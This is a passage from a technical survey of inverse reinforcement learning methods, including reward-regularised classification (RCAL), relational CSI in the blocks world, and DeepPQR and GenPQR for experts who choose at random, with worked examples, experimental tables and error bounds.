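The second set of experiments tested whether a recovered reward remains useful when the environment changes. Piot and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each problem, in which every action could still lead to the same next states but with different probabilities. The learners saw demonstrations only from the original problem, and the researchers compared their policies with an expert who was optimal in the altered one.

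The comparison included a perfect copy of the original expert's policy, which Piot and colleagues treat as the limit for any method that learns a policy directly. An imperfect copy might suit the new probabilities better, but only by chance.

| True reward | Perfect copy of the old policy | Reward learners |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each state-action pair | Stays close to optimal | Worse than the classifier |
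| Sparse | Loses much of its value | Better than the perfect copy, given enough data |
| State only | Loses much of its value | Better than the perfect copy, with less data |

The perfect copy also tests whether a learned reward merely restates the expert's policy. A reward that only marks the expert's actions leads back to the old policy whatever the transition probabilities are, so it would score the same as the perfect copy. With sparse and state-only rewards, the learned rewards scored better, so they must contain something beyond the expert's policy.

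SCIRL's extra information probably comes from the sequence of states in the recording. An expert whose reward depends on the state spends much of its time in rewarding states. SCIRL's shortcut gives extra weight to frequently visited states, which would produce a rough version of the true reward. As on the highway, a reward based only on visits might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one.

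The reward learners also needed the new transition probabilities to optimise their rewards. Without a model of the changed environment or data from it, a recovered reward does not provide this advantage. The changes were also limited. No action gained or lost a possible next state, so the experiments did not test changes such as a closed road or a new shortcut.

Piot and colleagues suggested learning one reward from demonstrations under several dynamics, to make it less sensitive to such changes. They had in mind applications with human users, where each person can be seen as a slightly different version of the same decision process. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, which also chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration it requests. It learned equally transferable rewards with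 up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

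## Reward-regularised classification and CSI for relational problems

On the random decision problems, the plain classifier did worse than the reward learners when the expert's reward was sparse, but the reward learners needed a model of the transitions to turn their rewards into policies. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) proposed a method between the two, called reward-regularised classification (RCAL). It trains a classifier and returns its policy, but during training it penalises the size of the reward that the classifier's scores imply.

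### A penalty on the implied reward

RCAL minimises

J(q) + (λ/N_P) Σ_j |q(s_j, a_j) − γ · max over a of q(s_j′, a)|,

where J is the large-margin loss averaged over the expert's decisions. The sum covers N_P recorded transitions (s_j, a_j, s_j′), which include the expert's and may include non-expert transitions. The number between the bars is r̂_j, which CSI computes with the inverse Bellman step after it has trained its classifier.

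An absolute-value penalty tends to make many of its terms exactly zero, so it favours sparse rewards. Piot and colleagues chose it because they assumed that the order of states matters most when the true reward is sparse.

If r̂ is zero, the score of an action equals γ times the best score in the next state. Suppose the recordings of the three-state line contain expert decisions in s2 and s3 only, plus one non-expert transition in each direction from s1. Without the penalty, a classifier with a separate score for each state and action would not learn to prefer either direction in s1. With the penalty, the expert's choice in s2 affects the prediction in s1. If the best score in s2 is 1, the penalty on the two transitions from s1 is zero only when right scores 0.5 and left scores 0.25. The sign of the scores also matters, because if the best score in s2 is −1, the penalty is zero only when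 right scores −0.5 and left scores 0.

The penalty takes the absolute value of each sample before averaging, so when transitions are random it is stricter than a penalty on the implied reward itself. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an action with a score of 0.5 leads with equal probability to states whose best scores are 0 and 2. The two samples are 0.5 and −0.5, so the implied reward is their average, 0, but the penalty is 0.5.

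### What the penalty does with and without non-expert transitions

The calculations in this subsection are not from Piot and colleagues. With expert-only data, the penalty can be zero without tying the scores of different states together. Suppose the scores satisfy every margin. Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state gives the expert's action a score of 0 everywhere, so r̂ is 0 on every expert transition, and the predictions don't change. A classifier that can set each state's scores separately therefore gains nothing from the penalty. Any benefit must come from limits on the score function, such as trees that give similar states the same score.

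Non-expert transitions prevent this, because the subtraction gives the other actions negative implied rewards. Suppose the data contain one transition for each state and direction on the line, and λ is 0.1.

| Scores | Left in s1, s2, s3 | Right in s1, s2, s3 | Implied reward for left | Implied reward for right | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
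| Four times the true Q-values | 1, 1, 6 | 2, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 1.33 |
| One minimum of RCAL's objective | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 2 | −0.75, −0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

All three sets of scores satisfy the margins, so only the penalty separates them. At the minimum shown, the scores for right equal the expert's true values, and the only positive reward is for going right in s3. The objective has other minima, but they all give this action a reward of at least 2/3 and going right in s1 no reward. RCAL's scores therefore indicate that the reward is in s3, which the plain classifier's scores did not.

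RCAL never outputs this reward. It learns one only in the sense that every score function is the optimal Q-function for exactly one reward. An analyst could compute that reward from the scores and the transitions, as CSI does, but optimising it on the same dynamics would only return the classifier's policy.

The reward would also transfer poorly in this example. If someone opens a door so that moving left from s1 leads straight to s3, going left is worth −0.75 + 0.5 · 2 = 0.25 under the reward in the last row, while going right is worth 0.5. The agent ignores the door because the reward penalises the move itself, wherever it leads. The agent went through the door under every state-only reward that SCIRL could recover from the line.

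### Boosting

The maximum inside the absolute value makes the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a local minimum. Piot and colleagues use boosting, which builds the score function as a weighted sum of small decision trees, so it needs no hand-chosen features. All scores start at zero. At each iteration, the algorithm computes which scores should rise or fall to reduce the objective, trains a tree to predict the direction of change from the state and action, and adjusts the scores to match. The i-th tree has weight 1/i.

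Each expert decision gives the tree two examples, one to raise the score of the expert's action and one to lower the score of the highest-scoring alternative, with the margin included. Each recorded transition with a positive r̂ also gives two examples, one to lower the score of the recorded action and one to raise the best score in the next state. If r̂ is negative, these two directions reverse. The tree can then extend the changes to similar states and actions missing from the data.

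### Highway driving and structured random problems

Piot and colleagues compared RCAL with SCIRL, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the same boosted classifier without the penalty. They set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.1, used 30 trees on the highway task, and optimised the recovered rewards by least-squares policy iteration on the recorded transitions. Unlike in the group's earlier tests, the reward learners did not have the exact transition probabilities.

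On the highway task, each of 100 data sets contained five expert trajectories. With only these, policy iteration did not converge and the reward learners failed. RCAL did better than the classifier without the penalty. The researchers then added 100 random trajectories of ten steps to each data set. With this extra data, SCIRL performed about as well as RCAL, though it needed longer expert trajectories, and both did much better than the classifier.

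Piot and colleagues stress that RCAL achieved this with 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features, one for each pairing of 729 states with five actions. A tree can split the states many times, so the number of trees isn't directly comparable to the number of features. RCAL's practical advantage is that nobody had to choose features for it.

The second test used random problems with a spatial structure, where each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states. States had two to five dimensions with at most ten values each, and one state in ten had a reward of 1. Over 100 problems with 100 expert trajectories each, RCAL performed best on average. Its lead over the unpenalised classifier was slight with expert-only data but large once the data included 100 random trajectories, as the calculation on the line would suggest. SCIRL and relative-entropy learning did poorly because policy iteration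 failed on the larger problems or the automatically chosen features did not suit them.

Both tests used sparse rewards, which suit RCAL's penalty. Geist reports that RCAL generally did better than classification and inverse reinforcement learning, even in settings that favoured one of them. He acknowledges that RCAL has no theoretical guarantee and, like other methods that return only a policy, performs poorly when the dynamics change.

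### One operator behind SCIRL, CSI and RCAL

*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2017) puts the group's algorithms into a common framework. Its central object is the set-policy, which assigns each state a non-empty set of actions instead of a single action. Every reward has an optimal set-policy, which assigns each state all the actions with the highest optimal Q-value in that state.

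Geist defines the inverse problem more carefully, with two stricter requirements, because requiring only that the expert's actions belong to the recovered reward's optimal set would still admit the zero reward. In the exact version, the optimal set must equal the expert's set of actions, and in the relaxed version it must lie inside that set. Under either requirement, every action that is optimal for the recovered reward is one the expert might take. So if the expert is optimal for the true reward, optimising the recovered reward on the same dynamics gives a policy that is also optimal for the true reward.

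The inverse Bellman step connects this problem to classification. It maps each score function to a reward, and no two score functions to the same reward. Score functions whose top-ranked actions form a given set-policy correspond one to one with the rewards for which that set-policy is optimal. Finding suitable scores and finding a suitable reward are then equivalent problems, and the algorithms differ in where they search:

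- CSI searches among score functions and converts the result into a reward afterwards.
- SCIRL searches among rewards that are weighted sums of features, and trains the weights so that the corresponding scores predict the expert's actions.
- RCAL searches among score functions but penalises those whose reward is large. Geist points out that the penalty could use any other measure of the reward's complexity.

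SCIRL fits this description only when training succeeds. Its scores are the expert's Q-values under the candidate reward, and these equal the optimal Q-values only if the expert is optimal for that reward.

The reward can contain something new despite the one-to-one correspondence, because the correspondence is with complete score functions and a classifier's predictions use only the ranking of actions within each state. The correspondence also depends on the transition probabilities. When these change, the same reward corresponds to different scores and possibly to a different policy, while the old scores still rank the actions as before.

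### RCAL as an offline baseline

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) later used RCAL as a baseline for learning from recordings without further interaction, in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*. They implemented RCAL's loss with a neural network instead of boosted trees. They gave every method only expert data and left out methods that output just a reward, since these can't produce a policy from that data alone.

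One test used records of intensive-care patients and asked each method to predict the clinicians' decisions on antibiotics and ventilators, which have four possible combinations. Averaged over 50 runs, the shares of correct predictions on unseen patients were:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' reward learner | 68.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 69.6% |
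| RCAL | 70.1% |
| Jarrett and colleagues' method | 72.0% |

The difference between RCAL and cloning is smaller than the standard error of either figure, which is 0.6 to 0.7 points. When the task covered only ventilators, RCAL scored marginally below cloning on a measure of how well the predictions rank the two choices. With only expert data, a flexible network can satisfy the penalty without changing its predictions, which may be why the penalty made so little difference.

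Jarrett and colleagues object that a sparsity penalty biases the result. Their method instead uses the freedom to shift all the scores in a state, training their overall level to model how often the expert visits that state. On four control tasks, with 1 to 15 expert trajectories, the method performed as well as or better than every baseline, including RCAL.

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, later returned to recovering the reward itself. They model experts as choosing partly at random, and resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward with an explicit normalisation instead of a preference for sparsity.

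### CSI with objects and relations

RCAL avoids hand-chosen features but still describes a state by a fixed list of measurements, which is awkward when the number of objects varies. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (2015), Munzer, Piot and colleagues adapted CSI to states described by objects and the relations between them.

They tested it on the blocks world, where a state is a list of facts such as "block A is on block B" or "block A is clear" (nothing is on top of it). The agent can wait, or move a clear block onto the floor or onto another clear block. In the "stack" task, the true reward is 1 when all blocks form one tower and 0 otherwise. In "unstack", it is 1 when every block is on the floor.

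CSI suited this setting because it works with any score-based classifier and any regression method. For the classifier, Munzer and colleagues used tree-boosted relational imitation learning (TBRIL), a method from Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues' *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains* (2011). TBRIL sums the outputs of several decision trees whose questions are logical formulas, such as whether some block is on another. For the regression, they used a single tree of the same type, built by the TILDE algorithm. This tree can also count objects, such as clear blocks. The formulas refer to "some block" rather than a particular one, so the trained trees apply to any number of blocks.

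Between the classifier and the regression, Munzer and colleagues add a step based on potential-based shaping. It adds a number t(s) to all the scores in each recorded state s, which leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the targets r̂. They use a search procedure to pick the values of t that minimise the entropy of the targets. Low entropy concentrates the targets on a few values, which suits a tree because each leaf outputs one number. For a sparse linear regression, they suggest instead minimising the sum of the targets' absolute values, which RCAL penalises. In the tests with different amounts of data, the shaping step always improved performance.

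Shaping cannot correct the differences between scores within a state. On the three-state line, if the reward depends only on the state, the score of right minus the score of left in s2 must equal the sum of the same differences in s1 and s3. A plain classifier's scores of 1 and 0 make this difference 1 in every state, so no choice of t can produce such a reward. The stack and unstack rewards also depend only on the state.

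### More blocks than in the demonstrations

The standard experiment used 15 expert trajectories, each ending when the expert first chose to wait, and 300 random transitions. Klein's published tests of CSI used only expert data, so these experiments also show how CSI performs when the regression includes non-expert transitions. Munzer and colleagues computed an optimal policy for each learned reward and compared its return with the expert's under the true reward. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

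For the stack task, rewards learned with one number of blocks worked almost equally well with another. The unstack rewards transferred worse because some of the learned trees depended on the number of blocks. Some trees gave a high reward when no block was on top of another, which is correct for any number of blocks, but others gave it when the number of clear blocks equalled the number in training. Both rules describe the same goal when there are four blocks, as in training, but with six the second rule is satisfied once four blocks are clear, so the agent stops two moves too early.

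An expert with four blocks behaves identically under both rewards, so the demonstrations could not distinguish them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies the general problem and proposes a criterion for choosing a policy when rewards that fit the same behaviour lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Munzer and colleagues instead changed the data to include demonstrations with both four and five blocks. This ruled out a fixed count, and the resulting reward transferred to six blocks.

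In these tests, however, learning a reward had no advantage over the classifier. TBRIL's policy transferred equally well to other numbers of blocks. Both methods could handle more objects because they shared a relational description.

### A block that cannot move

The reward did have an advantage when the dynamics changed. In this experiment, the agent optimised the learned reward by Q-learning, which improves estimates of Q-values through trial and error, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50,000 interactions, the researchers made one block immovable, so the agent could build a complete tower only on that block.

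The agent with the learned reward recovered a satisfactory policy, while TBRIL's performance stayed low. TBRIL could not adapt because it cannot learn from interaction, but the agent's recovery still suggests that the learned reward did more than mark the moves the expert would have made. If it had only marked those moves, further learning would have given the agent no reason to build on the fixed block.

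Limiting the reward tree to a depth of 2 instead of 4 improved performance after the change. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so it can distinguish only four levels of reward. That is enough to describe a finished tower but can capture little about the expert's individual moves. An inexact regression was also useful in Klein's highway test.

### Fifteen blocks

Five blocks can form 501 states, and fifteen can form about 6.6 × 10¹³. Munzer and colleagues sampled 1,000 states and measured the share in which every action ranked highest under the learned reward was also optimal for the expert. They ranked actions by assuming that the agent would follow the expert afterwards, so they did not have to solve the 15-block problem.

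The reward learned directly from 15-block problems scored about 0.85 on both tasks. TBRIL scored about 0.8 on stack, where the policy is complicated, and was perfect on unstack, where the policy is trivial. Rewards learned from a mixture of four- and five-block problems, with a tree of depth 2, scored above 0.98 on both tasks. The same depth limit hurt performance when the training data came from 15-block problems, because it removed important parts of the reward.

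A planner then used the rewards from the small problems to act with 15 blocks. In more than 95% of attempts, it reached the goal and stayed there for at least four steps within the first 40. This is stronger evidence than the share of matching actions, since the planner had to find whole sequences of moves without following the expert.

One stack reward learned with five blocks is highest for waiting when only one block is clear, which happens only when all five form a single tower. It is lower for putting a block on the floor, especially when the tower is complete. The true reward contains no such rule, so the learned reward tree describes both the goal and part of the expert's policy.

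## Experts who choose at random: DeepPQR and GenPQR

Real experts are rarely consistent. A driver who meets the same traffic twice may change lanes only once. SCIRL and CSI treat such variation as classification error, because they use only the action that scores highest. But if the expert chooses better actions more often, the frequencies indicate how much better one action is than another. DeepPQR and GenPQR train a classifier to estimate the probability of each action and compute a reward from these probabilities, much as CSI does with the scores of a classifier trained on a deterministic expert.

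### The softmax expert

Both methods assume that the expert follows a softmax policy:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how randomly the expert chooses. With two actions and τ = 1, the expert picks the action with the higher Q-value 73% of the time if the Q-values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. As τ approaches 0, the probability that the expert picks the best action approaches 1. From here on, τ is 1.

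The Q-values must allow for the fact that the expert will also choose at random later. They satisfy the soft Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

V(s) is a smooth version of the maximum. It exceeds the highest Q-value in the state by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The softmax formula then becomes

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This behaviour has two common explanations. Economists assume that each action brings an extra random payoff, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which the agent sees but the analyst does not. The agent takes the action with the highest total payoff. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields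 and shows that the two models give the same choice probabilities. It also explains that some such assumption is necessary because the best policy in an ordinary decision process is almost always deterministic, so an expert who mixes actions would not be optimal.

We can't tell from recorded choices which explanation is right. In the economists' version, the expert never makes a mistake, and its behaviour looks random only to someone who can't see the extra payoffs.

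### Reading value differences off choice probabilities

V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The choice probabilities therefore determine the differences between Q-values exactly. A large-margin classifier gives only their ranking.

*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) built an estimation method on this relationship. Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities determine value differences under a wide range of distributions for the hidden payoffs. The Gumbel case gives the simple formula above. They estimated how often people in each situation made each choice, then used those frequencies to calculate the future values. Most earlier studies required solving the agent's decision problem again for every set of parameters tried.

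Their main example is a couple deciding whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value depends only on the couple's future utility from the children they already have. Suppose 20% of couples in a given situation choose it. With Gumbel payoffs, the value of remaining fertile must then be higher than the value of sterilisation by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The analyst needs only the next period's choice probabilities to express the value of waiting one more period. Hotz and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model, which included temporary contraception, to data from the 1975 National Fertility Survey.

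The method requires observations from every situation that could arise, because it can't otherwise estimate how people would choose there. Hotz and Miller also warn that predicting responses to a change of regime means solving the new decision problem after all, unless the data include people whose behaviour matches what others would do under the new rules.

Hotz and Miller assumed a formula for the utility with a small number of unknown parameters. The lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach*, which follow a 2005 paper by Bajari and Hong, describe how to calculate the utility without such a formula. If one action has a utility of zero in every state, the Bellman equation for that action gives its value. Adding the value differences to this value gives the values of the other actions, which can then be used to calculate their utilities.

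### DeepPQR: one action with a known reward

In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) adapted this approach to neural networks. They call the action with the known reward the anchor action, a_A, and write its reward as g(s). The anchor action is usually to do nothing, with a reward of zero.

The softmax formula for the anchor action gives the value of any state as V(s) = Q(s, a_A) − log π(a_A | s). Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives an equation that contains only the anchor's Q-values:

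Q(s, a_A) = g(s) + γ · E[Q(s′, a_A) − log π(a_A | s′)].

This describes a decision problem with a single available action, so there is nothing to optimise. DeepPQR works through the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in that order:

1. Estimate the expert's policy π.
2. Estimate Q(s, a_A) by repeated regression on the recorded transitions in which the expert took the anchor action.
3. Calculate the other Q-values as Q(s, a) = Q(s, a_A) + log π(a | s) − log π(a_A | s).
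4. Train another network to predict V(s′) from s and a, and subtract γ times its prediction from Q(s, a) to get the reward.

For step 1, Geng and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its actions from the expert's. AIRL also produces a reward, but DeepPQR doesn't use it.

Geng and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the true reward exactly if the transition probabilities and the policy are known. When both are estimated, the error bound includes 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in log π over all states and actions.

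In simulations with 5 to 40 state variables, DeepPQR recovered the reward more accurately than three other methods. Two of them assume that the reward is linear or depends only on the state, and the simulations were designed to violate those assumptions.

Geng and colleagues also applied DeepPQR to the decisions of 11 airlines on whether to serve each of 1,770 city pairs. Staying out of a market was the anchor action, with a reward of zero. For American Airlines, the five markets with the highest estimated rewards all involved Dallas, the airline's largest hub. The estimated rewards also predicted entry decisions in January 2015 better than a linear model did. When the researchers raised the number of competitors in each market from five to nine, most airlines became less likely to enter, as expected, but American Airlines became more likely to enter. Geng and colleagues suspect that factors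 missing from the data distorted this result, and knowing the reward for staying out cannot correct for such factors.

### Log-probabilities as a perfect reward

An anchor action isn't always available. There may be no action with a known reward, or the expert may take such an action too rarely for step 2 to work. Van der Laan and colleagues developed GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward) to allow other assumptions. They first worked out what the expert's behaviour determines without any such assumption.

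Consider the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s), and suppose for the moment that the future is worth nothing. The Q-values then equal the log-probabilities, so

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(log π(a | s)) = log 1 = 0

in every state. The future is indeed worth nothing, as supposed, and the softmax of these Q-values is the expert's policy. No reward can fit the behaviour better, since this one reproduces every choice probability exactly. Yet it takes only a classifier to compute, with no information about where the actions lead. It restates the policy as a reward, like the reward of 1 for going right on the three-state line.

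To find the other rewards that fit, combine the softmax formula with the soft Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

Every fitting reward is therefore log π plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Conversely, using any bounded function of the state as the potential gives a reward that fits perfectly and has that function as its soft value. The choice probabilities determine only the differences in value between actions in a state, not the value of the state itself.

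### A normalisation that selects one reward

GenPQR fills this gap with a normalisation. The analyst picks a reference policy μ (a different use of the letter from SCIRL's feature expectation) and specifies the average reward g(s) that μ would earn in each state:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

If μ always takes the same action, that action is DeepPQR's anchor. The reference action can also vary by state. In a medical problem, for example, it could be to keep the current treatment. If μ weights every action equally and g = 0, the rewards in each state sum to zero. μ can also be the expert's own policy, with g estimated from separate records of how good the outcomes were in each state.

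Averaging the formula for r under μ turns the condition into an equation for V:

V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ · E_μ[V(s′)],

where E_μ averages over the next state when μ picks the action. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of the fixed policy μ under the reward g − log π. It is linear, because it contains no maximum, and it has exactly one bounded solution because γ is below 1. The normalisation therefore selects exactly one reward.

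In practice, van der Laan and colleagues solve an equivalent equation for a Q-function. Write (μQ)(s) for the average of Q(s, a) over the actions of μ. Then

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ · E[(μQ)(s′)],

and the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (μQ)(s) + g(s).

This intermediate Q is the Q-function of μ under the reward log π − g, not the expert's own Q-function. It differs from the recovered reward by an amount that depends only on the state.

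The algorithm takes recorded transitions (s_i, a_i, s_i′) and has two stages:

1. Train a classifier that estimates the probability of each action, and take the logarithm of its output.
2. Start with Q = 0. In each round, compute the target log π(a_i | s_i) − g(s_i) + γ · (μQ)(s_i′) for every transition, and fit a regression that predicts the target from (s_i, a_i). The fitted function is the new Q.

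After the last round, the formula above gives the reward. The procedure works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and any regression method. For continuous actions, an estimated probability density replaces the classifier.

The data can come from the expert alone, without the non-expert transitions or shortcuts that SCIRL and CSI needed. A softmax expert has some chance of taking any action, so a long enough recording of its behavior will include the results of each one.

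### Two states worked through

Suppose there are two states, s1 and s2, and the agent can stay or move to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for staying in s2 and 0 for everything else. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives values of about 1.765 for s1 and 2.462 for s2, and the choice probabilities in the table. An analyst sees only the choices and the transitions, but knows that moving always has a reward of 0. So μ always moves, and g is 0.

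| State and action | Probability | log π | Q | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, stay | 0.414 | −0.882 | −1.765 | 0 |
| s1, move | 0.586 | −0.534 | −1.765 | 0 |
| s2, stay | 0.794 | −0.231 | −1.462 | 1 |
| s2, move | 0.206 | −1.579 | −2.462 | 0 |

The two Q-values for moving depend only on each other. Q(s1, move) is −0.534 plus half of Q(s2, move), and Q(s2, move) is −1.579 plus half of Q(s1, move). Solving these equations gives Q(s1, move) = −1.765 and Q(s2, move) = −2.462. The Q-values for staying follow in one step. For example, Q(s2, stay) is −0.231 + 0.5 · (−2.462) = −1.462. Subtracting the Q-value of moving from the Q-value of staying in the same state gives the true reward.

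The regression rounds separate the immediate reward from future rewards. After one round, Q is log π, and the recovered reward is −0.348 for staying in s1 and 1.348 for staying in s2. The expert prefers to leave s1 only because s2 is a better state, but this first estimate counts that preference as immediate reward. Each further round halves the remaining error in Q.

### Comparing policies without a normalisation

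The second stage is unnecessary for comparing the values of policies. Van der Laan and colleagues proved that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy in a given state, so it cancels from the difference. In the example, starting from s2, always staying is worth 2 under the true reward and always moving is worth 0. With log π as the reward, the values are about −0.46 and −2.46, and the difference is again 2.

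Since all differences agree, the same policy has the highest value under both rewards. An analyst can therefore find the best policy for the expert's true reward, without the expert's randomness, by optimising log π.

This policy does not always choose the expert's most frequent actions. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the task, while action B gives no reward and leads to a state with ten actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the task. With γ = 0.5, the soft value of the ten-action state is log 10, so B has a Q-value of 1.15 and the softmax expert picks it 72% of the time. If log π is used as the reward, A's return is log 0.279 = −1.28. B's return is log 0.721 = −0.33 plus half of log 0.1, which makes −1.48. A's return is therefore higher by 0.2, the same difference as under the true reward.

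The log-probabilities therefore contain more than the classifier's prediction of what the expert will probably do, but they have to be added up over time, which requires knowing where the actions lead. Whether A is better for the expert depends on why the expert chooses at random. If the randomness comes from hidden payoffs, having ten options benefits the expert, because one of them is likely to have a high payoff when the expert chooses. The comparison leaves this benefit out.

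The theorem no longer applies when the dynamics change. Suppose someone swaps the controls in s1, so that "stay" takes the agent to s2 and "move" leaves it in s1. Under the true reward, the best plan from s1 is to press "stay" and then remain in s2, which is worth 1. With log π as the reward, that plan is worth −1.11 and pressing "move" in s1 forever is worth −1.07, so the agent never leaves s1 and earns no true reward. The normalised reward leads to the right choice because it doesn't include the advantage that moving had under the original controls. Van der Laan and colleagues say an analyst needs the normalisation when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when interpreting the reward itself.

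### The error bound

Unlike the theorems for SCIRL and CSI, which a reward of zero satisfies trivially, the bound for GenPQR limits the distance between the recovered reward and the true one, provided that the softmax model and the normalisation are correct. If r̂ is the recovered reward, then

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C₁ · { e_Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1−γ)) · e_π }.

All errors are root-mean-square averages over the states and actions in the data. The classification error e_π is the error in the estimated log π. The regression error e_Q measures how far the fitted Q is from the exact solution for that estimated policy. The formula applies to any classifier and any regression method, regardless of how they were trained.

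C₁ and C₂ measure coverage. C₁ is the largest ratio of the probability that μ takes an action to the probability that the expert takes it. If μ always takes an action that the expert picks 1% of the time, C₁ is at least 100, and if the expert never picks it, C₁ is infinite. C₂ multiplies C₁ by two ratios that compare distributions over states. One is large when the data contain few of the states that an agent following μ would visit often in the long run. The other is large when the recorded transitions lead to states that such an agent would seldom visit.

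We can calculate these numbers for the two-state example, assuming that the recorded states follow the expert's long-run behaviour. The last column shows how much the bound multiplies an error in log π.

| Reference policy μ | C₁ | C₂ | Multiplier of e_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 4.9 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Both actions equally often | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| The expert's own policy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

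The expert's own policy always has the best coverage, but using it requires knowing the expert's average reward in each state. "Always move" requires knowing only that moving gives zero reward, but it has the largest multiplier here. An analyst may have to choose between an assumption that is easy to justify and one that the data cover well.

Another theorem splits e_Q into its causes for the version with repeated regression. Stopping after K rounds leaves an error that shrinks like γ^K. The regression method may be unable to represent the targets, or limited data may make it fit them imperfectly. Errors in log π also carry over into the targets.

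The same theorem gives a weaker guarantee as the expert becomes more consistent. It bounds the error in log π by the classifier's average error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, multiplied by √(2/p), where p is the lowest probability of any action in any state. This factor is 14 at p = 0.01 and 141 at p = 0.0001. For a deterministic expert, log π is minus infinity for every action the expert never takes, and the method fails. Unlike the bound for DeepPQR, this one needs log π to be accurate only on average, not everywhere.

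### Experiments against DeepPQR

Van der Laan and colleagues tested GenPQR on an adapted version of Geng and colleagues' simulation, with five state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action had a known reward of zero. Each recording contained ten steps, and each result is an average over 100 repetitions. In the main comparison, DeepPQR and GenPQR received the same AIRL estimate of the policy and used neural networks for the remaining steps, so any difference in their results comes from how they recover the reward.

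| Recordings | Share of anchor actions | Mean squared error, DeepPQR | Mean squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's lead was largest when the anchor action was rare and data were scarce. With 200 recordings, DeepPQR had only 311 anchor transitions to learn the anchor's Q-values from, while GenPQR's regression used all 2,000 transitions. With 2,500 recordings and a more common anchor, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and both methods' learned rewards had a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward. GenPQR also took about 30% less time.

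The gap between the two methods' errors widened with more actions. With 2,500 recordings, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another test, with 1,000 recordings, compared different ways of carrying out each stage.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
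|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, policy from behaviour cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, policy from AIRL | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, policy from AIRL | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's own reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| log π as the reward | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The largest improvement came from replacing AIRL with an ordinary classifier, which predicted the expert's choices better and cut the total running time by more than four fifths. DeepPQR might have gained from the same change, but the comparison doesn't include DeepPQR with a classifier. The regression method also mattered, since GenPQR's error with boosted decision trees instead of neural networks was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's.

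The log-probabilities in the last row fit the estimated policy exactly but were the least accurate reward in the table, so a perfect fit to behaviour does not guarantee an accurate reward. Part of the error is a difference in level, since log-probabilities are never positive, but the low correlation indicates that the pattern is also wrong.

In the last experiment, the normalisation came from data. There were 20 actions and two separate samples, one with the expert's actions but no rewards, and one with states and noisy rewards but no actions. The second sample gives the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which can serve as g when μ is that policy. With 100 recordings in the second sample, this normalisation was about as accurate as the zero-reward anchor. With 5,000, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. When the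 researchers supplied the true π and g, the error was 0.10, so more than half of the 0.21 came from estimating them.

### If the normalisation is wrong

In all of these experiments the expert really was a softmax expert, and the assumed normalisation was correct. On real data an analyst can't check the normalisation against the expert's choices, because every normalisation fits them equally well.

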